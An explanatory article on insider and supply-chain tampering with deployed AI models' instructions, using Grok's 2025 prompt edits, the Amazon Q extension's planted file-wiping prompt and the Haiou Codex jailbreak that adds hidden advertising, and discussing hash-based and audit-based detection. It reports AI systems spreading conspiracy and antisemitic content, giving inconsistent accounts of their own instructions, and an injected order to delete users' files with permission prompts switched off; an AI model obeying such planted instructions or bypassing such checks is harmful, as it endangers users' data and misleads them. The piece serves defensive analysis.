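# Insider tampering with a deployed AI model's instructions, and how it can be detected

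## What a deployed model is made of and who can change it

Insider tampering with an AI model is a secret or unauthorized change to a working AI product by someone who has legitimate access to it, or who has obtained that access. These products run on large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time and that companies use to answer customers, write software and summarise documents. Training such a model takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, but an insider can change what users read in a minute, without retraining the model, by adding a sentence to its instructions or a filter on its answers.

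### The stack behind the chat window

Layers of software and text sit between the chat window and the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's products include custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model.

The lowest layer of a deployed model is its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. They are stored in one or more large files that stay the same between conversations. The operator, the company that runs the product, can also load an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that shifts the model's behaviour without changing the original files.

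When a user sends a question, the application gathers the text for the model to read. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users usually don't see. It adds descriptions of tools (programs the model can call, such as a search engine) and often some passages retrieved from a document store. The chat template, a small program, combines all of this with the user's question into one text, with markers that show where each message begins and which role it belongs to. Runtime software loads the weights, runs the text through them and collects the answer. An output filter may block or rewrite the answer before it reaches the user.

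The directive layer is anything added around or on top of the weights that steers what the model does. Arrangements differ between companies, but the following is typical.

| Part | Who can usually edit it | Does an edit change the weights? | Record the edit leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A few engineers at the developer; for an openly released model, anyone with a copy | Yes | A different file; training logs |
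| Adapter | Machine-learning staff at the developer or operator | No, it adds new weights beside the old | An extra file and a setting that loads it |
| Chat template | Whoever packages or serves the model | No | A changed text file, or a changed field inside the model file |
| System prompt | Application developers, product staff, sometimes anyone with an administrator's login | No | A dated entry if the prompt is under version control; otherwise a line in a console log, or nothing |
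| Tools | Application developers; outside suppliers | No | Code history, which may sit with the supplier |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can write to the document store | No | The store's edit history, if it keeps one |
| Runtime software | Infrastructure engineers; the cloud provider | No, though it selects which file to load | Deployment logs and version numbers |
| Output filter | Safety or product staff | No | Code or configuration history |

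The changes in seven of the eight rows leave the original weights unaltered. The system prompt and the document store tend to have the most editors and the least complete records, which makes them hard to protect.

Much of a model's conduct comes from its weights. The AI company Anthropic uses a document of values in training its Claude models. This document runs to more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Changing what a model learned from the document takes more training, while changing the system prompt takes only a text editor. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that system prompts may change rapidly.

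### Why an added instruction works

Developers sell one model to thousands of businesses with different needs, so they train it to follow instructions. Because instructions can conflict, they also train it to rank them, and researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the hierarchy from plain instruction following because it concerns which instruction prevails when sources of different priority disagree.

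OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. Next come system messages from OpenAI, then messages from the developer who builds an application, then messages from users, and last, guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. What a business calls its system prompt usually sits at the developer level. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its service and the end users.

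*IH-Challenge*, a paper from a team at OpenAI (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), defines the rule exactly. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible answers, and goes through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. Source i accepts only the answers in a set Cᵢ. If any of the answers still permitted are in Cᵢ, the permitted set becomes Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none are, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, and the model ignores source i's instruction.

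Real models don't always follow this rule, but training makes them follow it more often. Guo and colleagues used one model to write messages designed to make another, GPT-5-Mini, break a higher-ranking instruction. A short program scored whether each answer followed that instruction, and the researchers used the scores to train GPT-5-Mini further. On a separate test of conflicts between developer and user, its score for following the developer's instruction rose from 83% to 95%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the boundary as brittle in recent evaluations, with models sometimes giving too much weight to the user's request. A persistent user can therefore occasionally persuade a model to ignore an operator's instruction.

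This training protects higher-ranking instructions from the people below them, but it gives the model no way to check who wrote those instructions. In OpenAI's scheme, the application, not the model, assigns each message its role. A sentence that a rogue employee adds to the system prompt therefore carries the same marker as the sentences the legal department approved. Guo and colleagues found that training made their model more resistant to fake system messages that an attacker inserts from a lower-ranking position, but an insider can edit the real system message.

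Researchers often analyse attacks on language models as failures of the instruction hierarchy; *IH-Benchmark* treats jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model reads) in this way. But when an insider edits the system prompt, the hierarchy works as its designers intended, and the better the model has been trained to follow it, the more reliably the insider's instruction takes effect. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five levels, with the developer's system prompt second from the top. An instruction inserted there takes priority over the settings for each user, the user's own message and everything the model retrieves.

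A crude instruction added by an insider may still fail. OpenAI's root rules are meant to stop its models from contributing to violations of the law, and models should also disregard an instruction they have reason to think is a mistake. An instruction that reads like an ordinary business preference is unlikely to trigger either safeguard.

### One added line at a bank

Suppose a bank runs an assistant for its retail customers. It rents the model from a developer and has written a forty-line system prompt covering tone, privacy and which questions to pass to staff. Someone then adds a line telling the assistant to favour the bank's own funds when customers ask about investing.

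The weights are unchanged, bit for bit. The chat template, the tools, the documents about each fund, the runtime software and the output filter are also unchanged, and the bank uses no adapter. One text file is about a dozen words longer, and new conversations start from the longer version.

The next morning, a customer asks for a fund that tracks the world's stock markets. The answer is courteous and fluent. It recommends the bank's fund first and describes it correctly, including the fee of 0.6% a year. It mentions a rival fund that charges 0.2% only in the last sentence, or not at all. On savings of $20,000, the difference is $80 a year. Every statement in the answer is true, and the customer can't compare it with the answer the same question would have produced the day before.

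The customer's request and the added line overlap, in Guo and colleagues' terms, because many answers both name a suitable fund and put the bank's fund first. The assistant can therefore satisfy both without a visible conflict. A customer who tells it to leave out the bank's funds altogether might create a conflict, and then the ranking favours the bank.

OpenAI's norm of objectivity would not necessarily prevent this, because OpenAI treats it as a default that explicit instructions can override, and the forty-first line is explicit. The company has promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principles but, within the limits of its usage policies, does not require them to.

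If the customer asked the assistant about its instructions, a refusal would reveal little, because an honest bank's assistant might refuse in the same words. Developers train models to keep system prompts confidential when an operator wants that, and Guo and colleagues count system prompt extraction among the attacks that a good hierarchy should resist. The bank itself may not know all of the assistant's instructions. OpenAI can insert system messages that rank above a developer's, and the Spec says that developers may not know what those messages contain or that they exist.

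### Who counts as an insider

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, call someone an insider when an organisation has trusted that person and the person breaks the trust through conduct that could do harm. They locate the danger in the legitimate access that trust brings. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, draw two elements from American government definitions: authorized access, and actions that can do damage whether or not the person intends it. One of their examples is a principal network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its own network, using access that came with his job. (Both papers also treat AI systems themselves as possible insiders, which is a different problem.)

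For tampering with a deployed model, an insider is most usefully defined by access alone, as a person whose legitimate access lets them change the system or an outsider who has obtained such access. Checks at hiring are not enough. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active after joining, and that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gave them.

A product manager with editing rights and a sales target to meet could have added the bank's forty-first line without asking anyone, which would make it an unauthorized change. If the bank keeps an edit log, the log would show the manager's name and no approval. The line would probably never have reached a customer if the system had required a second person to approve every edit.

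The bank's management may instead have approved the line without telling customers, which makes it an authorized but undisclosed change. Every internal record is then in order. The approved copy of the prompt contains the line, so comparing it with the running copy shows no difference. Publishing the prompt would reveal the line. If the prompt isn't published, outsiders can learn of the line only by testing the model's answers or from an employee who discloses it.

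The remaining possibility is that an outsider uses an insider's credentials. For example, somebody tricks an engineer into giving up a password, then logs in from another country and adds the line. The log shows the name of the engineer, who knows nothing about it. Comparing the instructions with the approved copy reveals the line, and a second approver could have blocked it if the intruder held only one account. To determine whether the engineer or an intruder made the change, investigators need login records showing the device, place and time.

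Customers would see the same answers in each of these cases. Their transcripts could show a slant towards the bank's funds, but not who introduced it or whether the bank had agreed to it.

Security specialists divide what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the bank's case, the damage is to integrity, the property that a system has not changed secretly or without authorization. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives a similar definition for AI systems. The word "secretly" matters here because it covers a change that management approved but hid from the people it affected. Confidentiality is intact because nobody has stolen the weights or read a customer's file, and availability is intact because the assistant answers all day.

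### Evidence from outputs and evidence from components

An investigator can study the answers that the assistant gives, or the parts it consists of.

A black-box audit examines a model using only its inputs and outputs. Suppose testers asked the bank's assistant a hundred questions about investing before the edit, and it put the bank's fund first in 30 answers. When they repeated the test after the edit, it did so in 60. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is roughly 7 percentage points. The 30-point increase is about four and a half times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. No single customer could have noticed the change. To detect it, the testers needed the earlier answers or an unaltered copy of the assistant for comparison, and they had to think of asking about funds.

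In a white-box audit, the examiner can also read the weights and the model's internal activity. This extra access helps only if it covers the part that was changed. An auditor who received only the weights behind the bank's assistant would find no trace of the forty-first line.

Checks on components are simpler. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a forty-line prompt or several hundred gigabytes of weights. If the bank had stored the prompt's hash on the day of approval and recomputed it every hour, it would have learned of the edit within the hour. To see what the edit was, the bank would also need a diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions, because a hash shows only that the file changed. A manifest, which lists a system's components with the hash of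 each, extends the check to the rest of the stack.

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the copy on record, but that copy may itself contain the line that management approved. The check also covers only the items someone listed. Some applications build the system prompt for each conversation from several sources, so the operator has to hash each source and the code that joins them. Customers can't run these checks because the files are on servers that belong to the bank or its suppliers. Unless one of those companies publishes its records or gives an auditor access, outsiders can examine only the model's answers.

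## Grok in 2025: three changes to its instructions

Grok is a chatbot from the company that Elon Musk founded as xAI, which kept that name throughout 2025. The company has since become the AI unit of SpaceX. Musk announced in October 2026 that he would rename it again, from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). By the end of that month SpaceX was running a partner programme under the new name, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, as Kovar reported in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program* (2026).

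Users of the social network X can tag @grok in a post and get a short public reply. In 2025, three changes to Grok's instructions each altered its answers and caused a public row. xAI said all three changes were in the directive layer, not the weights.

### February: an instruction to ignore certain sources

xAI released its Grok 3 model in the third week of February. On 23 February, an X user who posts as Wyatt Walls published a line from its prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." His post, which Latin Times (2025) reproduced, placed the line in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. Grok could still search the web when someone asked who spread the most misinformation on X, but the instruction told it to disregard any source that named these two men.

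Users could find the line because xAI did not stop Grok from revealing its prompt. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), they asked Grok who the biggest spreader of misinformation was and told it to show its reasoning, which included the instruction. The instruction did not work reliably. VentureBeat reported that Walls briefly got around it and received an answer that criticised both men.

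Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the change the same day. In posts collected in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had no part in it.

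Babuschkin described an employee who thought the change would help and made it without asking, though news reports called the employee rogue. Whatever the motive, one person could rewrite the live instructions of a widely used product alone. Babuschkin did not say when the edit went live, so outsiders can't calculate how long it took to find. It can have affected Grok 3's users for about a week at most, because the model had been public only that long.

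He also wrote that "the system is working as it should", since users could read the prompts. Outsiders caught the change, but only after it reached the public. Deployment software that blocks any prompt edit until a second person approves it would have caught the change before release.

### May: an edit that appeared in unrelated replies

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that white farmers there are the victims of an organised extermination. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of the questions, including ones about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with 'white genocide'?* (2025) includes an account from Jen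 Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who posted a photograph from a dog show with the words "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject.

xAI gave its explanation on Thursday evening, having ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, it said, somebody had modified the prompt of the reply bot on X without authorization. The edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Unlike Babuschkin in February, the company said that it had a review process for prompt changes and that this process "was circumvented", a phrase that Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes. It had by then reversed the edit.

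Users again noticed first. *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025), a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, dates their discovery to Wednesday afternoon. The edit was made at 3:15 AM in California, or 6:15 AM in New York, so it had been live for at least about six hours even if "afternoon" means New York time. The replies stopped within a few hours of the first complaints, and many were deleted, so it is hard for outsiders to count how many people saw one. An hourly check of the running prompt against xAI's approved copy would have raised an alarm by about 4:15 AM California time.

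The edit was easy to spot because it affected answers to unrelated questions. Someone who asked about a pitcher's pay and read about farm attacks in South Africa could tell something was wrong without comparing the reply to an earlier one. The replies were also public, so users could see that strangers were getting the same thing, and CNBC reproduced them from several accounts, which ruled out doctored screenshots. Golbeck concluded that somebody had programmed the response in and made a mistake, so it appeared "a lot more often than it was supposed to".

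Platformer reported that two outside computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media guessed that the system prompt had been changed, because editing it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output for someone who doesn't care about side effects. Platformer contrasted this with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic's researchers made a model keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge by finding the internal features that represented the bridge and amplifying them, which takes far more work than editing a system prompt.

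If the edit had applied only to questions about South Africa, every affected reply would have been on topic, and a slanted one would have looked like ordinary chatbot bias. A reader would have needed an earlier answer for comparison, and one happened to exist. On 13 May, Musk had shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, with the claim that each stood for a murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* recounts that when users asked Grok about it, Grok replied that the monument commemorates farmers of any race. A different answer on 14 May would have been suspicious but weak evidence, because chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next.

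The February edit supports this reasoning. It affected only questions about misinformation, and what gave it away was the text of the instruction.

Finding an on-topic shift from answers alone takes a planned comparison. The New York Times later made one, which The Decoder summarised. The newspaper took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the interface that xAI sells to programmers, repeating them with different system prompts that the company had used in the past. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" when given the prompt of 16 May, but gave a verdict when given the prompt of early July. The newspaper found that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right. This method requires the text of each prompt,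 and xAI's statement about 14 May described the edit without quoting it.

### How far the "rogue employee" account holds

xAI disclosed the time of the May edit, the component it affected, and the fact that it broke company policy and got around review. It did not name the person or explain how the change was made, as *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out. Engadget noted that the company also kept quiet about any consequences for the staff involved. Without knowing how somebody circumvented the review, outsiders can't judge whether a new review would be any harder to circumvent.

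Babuschkin had plainly used the word "employee" in February, but applying it to the May incident requires inference. Gizmodo observed that xAI's May statement suggests someone inside the company but avoids the wording one would expect if an ordinary employee had done it. The clearest hint is xAI's promise of measures so that its employees "can't modify the prompt without review". That fits an employee acting alone, but it doesn't rule out an intruder with an employee's password or an employee acting on a request from someone senior.

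Gizmodo suspected that Musk himself was involved. He had promoted the white genocide claim for months, and Grok had contradicted the post he shared the day before the edit. He was travelling to Qatar when the edit was made at 3:15 AM Pacific, which was early afternoon there. This evidence is circumstantial, and Gizmodo wrote that it had no proof of his involvement. It also suggested an explanation that fits the same facts, that staff may have seen Grok correct their boss and tried to tilt it in his favour. The edit log and login records would probably show who was responsible, but xAI has published neither.

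The sources also disagree about whether xAI linked the edit to a statement Grok made a day or two later, when it expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. DeepLearning.AI's item reports that xAI attributed the statement to the same unauthorized change, whereas The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

### Why Grok's explanations are weak evidence

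While xAI stayed silent, many people asked Grok what had happened. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it "appears I was instructed" to raise the topic, and that the likely source was Musk's influence. By Thursday morning it was telling CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. Straight Arrow News' *Musk's Grok giving unsolicited comments about 'white genocide' in South Africa* quoted another reply, in which Grok blamed "a misalignment in my training data". Grok also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the added instruction. That version came closest to xAI's later statement, but nobody outside the company has been able to check the wording.

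A language model describes its instructions the way it produces any other output, by continuing the text it is given. If that text includes the system prompt, the model can copy from it. Grok did this in February, and Babuschkin confirmed that the copied line was real. But a model can just as fluently produce an instruction that nobody wrote. It also has no access to the edit log, so it can't look up who changed the prompt or when. Once xAI had restored the old prompt, Grok's denial on Thursday may have been accurate about its instructions at the time but wrong about Wednesday's.

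Grok can also search the web and X, so its explanations of its own behaviour can draw on what other people have written about it. Its Wednesday answers to CNBC cited users' posts and news stories about its odd behaviour. A journalist who treats such an answer as confirmation is counting other people's guesses twice. In July, xAI found the same weakness in its next model, Grok 4, which responded to a question about its surname by searching the internet and picking up a meme about itself. When asked for its opinions, the model searched for Musk's. The company then added an instruction that the model should not trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025).

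Leading questions make a model's account of its own instructions less reliable. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison passed on a report from a user of the most expensive version of Grok 4. The user asked for the system prompt and got a refusal, then asked whether the prompt contained an instruction not to reveal it. Grok answered "Yes," apparently admitting secrecy. Willison later added that the refusal might be a display fault, and that Grok might have been finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search.

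When several people extract the same line word for word in separate conversations, it is stronger evidence than an explanation from the model, since invented text tends to vary. The line still needs checking against the operator's records.

### July: retired instructions return through a code update

Two changes to Grok's instructions took effect within about two days in July, and xAI blamed only one of them for what followed.

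xAI made the first openly. It told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as it could substantiate them. Czopek dates this to the holiday weekend of 4 July. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, put it on Monday 7 July when he spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The Verge, a technology news site, reported the new wording that Monday.

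The second change came late the same night. The next day, 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length from xAI's explanation, published on 11 July. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated "an upstream code path" for @grok, meaning software that runs before the model produces a reply. The update unexpectedly brought in a set of "deprecated instructions", which xAI had retired. It was live for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline at about 3 PM on 8 July. This matches Czopek's timeline, in which the Grok account disowned its earlier posts at about 6 PM Eastern (3 PM Pacific).

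xAI looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system to see whether the fault disappeared. It identified three passages in Grok's instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, the three together made Grok put engagement ahead of its other values and match hate speech that was already in a thread.

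Musk's explanation on 9 July was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This agrees with the part of the statement about hostile threads, but Musk didn't mention that the company itself had instructed Grok to match them. Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, which user manipulation can't explain.

It is unclear whether the openly published edit contributed. xAI did not list it among the causes. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation that owns Czopek's publication, told her that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds, and that encouraging political incorrectness will produce a great deal of it. The published line and the first of the three retired lines encourage similar behaviour. Separating their effects would require running the bot with each line alone, which only xAI could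 do because only it had the full system.

The company says it noticed the bad replies itself, on the morning of 8 July. Even if it noticed them just before noon, the bot kept posting for another three hours.

### The promises of May, tested in July

After the May edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok" (quoted by Cheddar). It also promised extra checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

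Reporters were quoting the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI had chosen to publish, a day before the antisemitic posts. But publication did not reveal the instructions that xAI blamed. Willison found that the line about not being afraid to offend appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and the published text did not include all the instructions given to the bot.

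The July update seems to raise a different review problem from the May change. xAI never called the July update unauthorized, and nothing in its statement suggests that anyone evaded a check, but it also didn't say whether anyone had reviewed the update. A reviewer may have approved the new code without seeing the old instructions it would pull in, because those lines were already in the system and would not have shown up as new text. A rule that covers only edits to the prompt file would not prevent this. The review has to cover the complete instructions that the new code assembles for the model, and someone has to test the bot's replies with those instructions before release.

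Of its promises, xAI did worst at keeping the one to have a team monitor Grok at all hours. That team should have been watching when the update went live at 11 PM. The statement doesn't say when the first antisemitic reply appeared, so it is unknown how long it took anyone to notice, but Grok kept posting for three more hours after xAI's staff had seen the problem.

The published Grok prompts have since become outdated. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that they had last changed on 18 November 2025, although three of the company's other projects had changed that September.

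## Amazon Q in 2025: an unauthorized instruction in an official release

In the same month that a code update brought retired instructions back into Grok, an outsider used Amazon's software updates to send customers an instruction Amazon had never approved. The product was Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that programmers can add as an extension to Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the extension's download page showed more than 964,000 installations since its launch.

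Version 1.84.0 of the extension contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A mistake in the surrounding code kept the instructions from reaching the assistant.

### How an outsider got an insider's access

AWS develops the extension in public on GitHub. Anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, but only accounts with write access can commit changes, meaning add them to the code. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, turns the code into a finished product. To fetch the code, CodeBuild needs a token, a string of characters that works like a password.

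According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder used the extension's "inappropriately scoped" token to commit malicious code. In a companion bulletin on CodeBuild, AWS (2025) described the weakness that exposed the token. CodeBuild could automatically build pull requests, including those from strangers. A build runs code written by the pull request's author, and that code could access the token. Because the token also gave write access, whoever took it could change the extension without anyone accepting a pull request.

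404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, which broke the story, reported the hacker's claim to have simply submitted a pull request, and SC Media repeated the hacker's boast of receiving "admin credentials on a silver platter". According to AWS, the hacker did begin with a pull request, but extracted the credentials rather than being given them.

The pull request has not surfaced. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* describes a search of a public archive of GitHub activity, which found nothing from the hacker's account in this repository in June 2025, the month the hacker named. (Zenity sells security for AI agents.) Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the hacker had the token before using it.

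### From the commit to the clean version

The archive did preserve the later steps, and Zenity Labs used it to date them.

| Event | Time in July 2025 (UTC) |
|---|---|
| The intruder commits the instruction, then a change to the packaging script that will include it | 13 July, 20:10 and 20:30 |
| AWS releases version 1.84.0 | 17 July, 20:29 |
| AWS removes the packaging change | 18 July, 23:21 |
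| AWS releases a clean version, 1.85.0 | 19 July, 03:58 |
| 404 Media publishes its story | 23 July, 14:02 |
| AWS publishes its first bulletin | 24 July, 01:00 |

Version 1.84.0 was thus the latest version for about 31 hours. News reports implied a much longer period. Toulas (2025) wrote in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* that security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July and that the clean version followed the next day. The commit record contradicts this, and Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* also dates the removal to 18 July. The incident became public on 23 July.

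AWS found the commit while investigating a different problem, the weakness in CodeBuild, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported. AWS has not given the date of their report, but the removal on 18 July suggests that it had the report by then. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that a customer complained or that the assistant misbehaved. If the researchers had reported the weakness a few weeks later, the next release would probably have contained the instruction too.

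The intruder's changes were in a public repository for four days before the release, and there is no sign that anyone noticed them. Afterwards, public records let outsiders compare version 1.84.0 with its predecessor and correct the dates given in the press, even though AWS appeared to be deleting related pull requests and other activity from GitHub, according to The Stack.

AWS waited almost five days after releasing the clean version to tell the public, so anyone still running 1.84.0 had no warning during that time.

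### Whether the instruction ran

AWS changed its account of the damage. In the first version of its bulletin, it wrote that someone had "attempted" a change and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". Two days later, it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension, but said a syntax error had stopped it from running. In December, the company still told Fortune (2025) that it had mitigated "an attempt".

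According to the official vulnerability description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the added code ran when a user started the extension, but its call to Amazon Q's command-line tool failed because of a syntax error. This would explain why, as Toulas noted, some people reported that the code had executed without doing harm.

Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist quoted in The Stack, doubted that Amazon could know its customers were unharmed. The text told the assistant to record its deletions on the user's machine, where AWS couldn't see them. But AWS reached its conclusion by reading the code, and every copy of version 1.84.0 contained the same error, so the call should have failed everywhere. It is harder to rule out that the intruder used the token to make other changes that nobody has noticed. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, asked AWS to say what else the token gave access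 to and how long its repositories had been vulnerable.

The hacker told 404 Media that the text was "a wiper designed to be defective", planted to see whether Amazon would acknowledge its poor security. Whether or not the error was deliberate, only the error stopped the instruction from reaching the assistant. The call would also have switched off the tool's requests for permission, so users would have had no chance to refuse. A model might still have refused such a blunt order to destroy its user's files. The vulnerability's severity score of 5.1 out of 10 applies to the code as released, with the error in it.

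### Why the release had Amazon's authority

Once the intruder's change was in the main code, Amazon's own packaging script added the text, and AWS published the result as official version 1.84.0. Customers who installed it trusted Amazon and had no way of knowing that a stranger had written part of it. On their computers, the added lines were part of Amazon's program like any others.

Unlike the Grok edits, which changed a system prompt on a server, this edit was in software on customers' computers. That software would have passed the text to the assistant as if the user had typed it. The edit didn't change the model's weights either, so testing the model on Amazon's servers would have revealed nothing.

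Checking a digital signature on version 1.84.0 would not have revealed the unauthorized instruction. A signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. Automated release systems sign whatever they have just built, and this instruction went in before the build finished, so the signature would have been genuine. Build provenance, a signed record of where a release came from, would also have correctly listed Amazon's official repository as the source.

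Hashes have the same limit if the only copy on record is the one AWS published. They can still help after an incident, and AWS's later bulletin gives the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0 so that companies can search their machines for the bad copy.

### What would have stopped it sooner

A read-only token would have stopped the intruder on 13 July, because GitHub would have rejected the commit. A build service needs to read code to test a stranger's pull request, but it doesn't need to change it. AWS now advises its customers to revoke write permissions they don't need, and not to build pull requests from untrusted contributors automatically. Matt Moore of Chainguard, a software security company, told The Stack that he recommended short-lived credentials, since a stolen token is of little use once it expires.

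AWS itself had trouble getting these settings right. In late August 2025, about a month after the incident, the security company Wiz reported a related weakness to AWS, according to TechRadar's *Critical AWS supply chain vulnerability could have let hackers take over*. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) names four affected repositories. Their filters were supposed to let only trusted accounts start a build, a measure AWS had recommended in July, but they were too loose, and Wiz showed that it could commit code to one of the repositories. AWS says it fixed the filters within 48 hours, then audited its other open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had exploited the weakness.

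A second reviewer could also have caught the change on 13 July, and GitHub lets projects require one. Zenity Labs could not determine how the intruder's commit got into the main code, but it noticed that three people reviewed the removal on 18 July, which was unusual for this project.

A reviewer might still have approved the change. The edit only made the packaging script download another file, which contained the instruction. Someone who read the edit alone would have seen an odd download step and no mention of deleting anything. Anyone who reviewed xAI's July update may have faced a similar problem.

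For this reason, it helps to check the instruction text itself when the product is built. The build system would open the finished package, extract all the text intended for a model and compare its hashes with a list of approved hashes. If it found text that wasn't on the list, it would halt the release until someone had read that text. On 17 July, this would have stopped version 1.84.0 before any customer received it. The check has to examine the package that customers will get, because the altered script added the file only to that package and left the test builds clean. The check is also easier to run if developers keep all their instructions for the model in one place instead of scattered through the program.

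Itay Ravia of Aim Security, another security company, suggested to SC Media that software inside the editor should detect malicious instructions automatically. Such a detector would probably have caught an order to delete everything, but it might well miss the bank's forty-first line. Comparing the instructions with an approved list would catch both, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the text means.

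### Haiou: instructions changed on the user's machine

None of these checks would help against a change made after release. *Prompt Adware* (Check Point, November 2026) describes one such case, a free bundle of files called Haiou that alters Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People install Haiou as a jailbreak, to make Codex carry out tasks it would otherwise refuse. The bundle also adds a rule to Codex's global instruction file, which applies to every session. The rule makes Codex answer an ordinary greeting with an advertisement for a paid gateway, a service that relays requests to AI models. Check Point calls this "prompt adware".

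The weights and OpenAI's Codex program are unchanged. The person with access is the user, who agreed to install a jailbreak but probably not an advertisement. Some users may not have chosen Haiou, because it also comes inside Codex-X, a tool for configuring Codex. The Haiou repository had 403 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, when The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) appeared. Duggan's *A Free Codex Jailbreak Rewrites the Agent's Instructions* (2026) reports that Codex-X had more than ten times as many two days later, but Duggan did not test whether every copy of Codex-X installs the advertisement.

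Check Point found Haiou among an attacker's tools on a badly configured server, but found no evidence that the bundle's author was involved in crime. The company's Pedro Drimel Neto explains in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) that its researchers discovered the advertising rule by examining what the bundle changed in Codex, not only whether the jailbreak worked. The bundle had been on GitHub since 10 July, so the advertisement may have gone unreported for almost four months. Users could see the advertisement but might not have known which file produced it.

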